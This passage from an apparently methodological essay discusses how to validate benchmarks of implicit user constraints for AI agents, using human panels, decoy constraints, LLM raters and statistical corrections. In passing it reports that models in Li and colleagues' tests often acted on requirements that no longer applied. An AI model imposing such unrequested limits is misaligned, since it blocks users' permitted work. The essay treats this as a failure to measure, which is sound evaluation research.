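The verdict questions come afterwards and mix the real constraints with decoys that people should reject. One decoy might say that the assistant had to get written approval before deleting any file. Another could reuse the backup constraint in a version of the folder where every file has a recent backup. Decoys expose people who click "yes" without reading and models that read a limit into every request. The second problem is a real danger because the models in Li and colleagues' tests often acted on requirements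 that no longer applied. A decoy is only the builder's guess at what people will reject, so if most people accept one, the builder should treat it as a possible constraint.

Asking both questions gives the builder a lower and an upper bound on the true share. The builder can certify a constraint if enough people mention it unprompted, and reject it if too few accept it even after reading it. Constraints that pass one question but fail the other are the hardest for people, so a model's results on them are worth reporting separately.

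A random sample shows how well the model rates scenarios on the current list, but builders will want to use it on scenarios they haven't written yet. To test how well it handles new kinds of scenarios, they can choose the prompt using constraints about files and calendars, then measure the error rates on constraints about payments or private messages. If the rates are much higher on the new types, the model should decide only on the types that people have checked.

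The model rater should come from a different developer than the agent, though this removes only some of their shared errors. The human ratings can be used to measure the rest. Among the constraints that people accept, the builder compares the agent's failure rate on those the model rater accepted with its failure rate on those the model rater rejected. In the earlier illustration where the model rater and the agent shared 15 errors, the agent failed on 5 of the 50 accepted constraints (10%) and 15 of the 20 rejected ones (75%). Similar rates would mean that the model rater's rejections barely distort the agent's score.

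Developers update and retire models, so the builder has to repeat the check whenever the model changes. Running a new model on the saved constraints costs almost nothing, but the builder must have kept them private so that they don't end up in its training data. The human answers also become outdated as people's expectations change.

### Trust, correct or walk away

Tigre and Souto propose three possible verdicts on a simulated panel of consumers. "Trust" means using its answers as they are, "Correct" means using them with a statistical correction based on human data, and "Walk Away" means not using them. Checks that involve only models can lead to Walk Away, but never to Trust. If several models rank a set of constraints in completely different orders, a builder can rule out the models as raters without paying any human raters. But agreement between models doesn't establish that they are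 right. When three models estimated how warmly Democrats, independents and Republicans felt about the Democratic Party, all three ranked the groups correctly. Yet the real average among Democrats was 73 out of 100, and the models estimated it at 90, 84 and 55.

To use Correct with Tigre and Souto's method, the builder must know who was invited to the panel as well as who answered, and must be able to explain non-response from the information on record about those people. When Tigre and Souto hid some human answers in a way that depended on the answers themselves, the corrected estimates were off by more than five points on a 100-point scale, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. If people who think of backups are also more likely to finish a survey about files, the share of the panel who think of them will be too high, and no model can correct that.

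A model that is too unreliable to judge single constraints can still help estimate what share of the whole set is inferable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set with human ratings to bound the model's error rates. It then looks for the share and the error rates within those bounds that best explain all the ratings, human and model. In the worked example, the paper's default bounds would be roughly 89% to 96% for how often the model accepts constraints that people accept, and 40% to 60% for those that people reject.

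On real data, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods such as *PPI++*, and by up to about 30% with separate bounds for the model's more and less confident ratings. The gains were largest when human ratings were scarce. The method introduces a small bias if the true error rates fall outside the bounds.

Trust requires human answers showing that the model is calibrated in every subgroup that matters. Tigre and Souto accept slopes between 0.5 and 1.5, which is too loose for a fixed threshold. They are also inconsistent about whether a slope outside that range calls for correcting the model or not using it. They are stricter about scope, limiting Trust to "this question family, this model version, now".

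Their data support that restriction. When GPT-4.1-mini imitated 2,058 people, its answers about which groceries they would buy at a given price correlated with their real answers at 0.86. The correlation was only about 0.39 for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. Overlooking a backup is probably more like that mistake than like deciding whether to buy groceries. A builder who has only checked whether a model predicts which limits people find reasonable therefore has little reason to trust its predictions of which limits they would think of.
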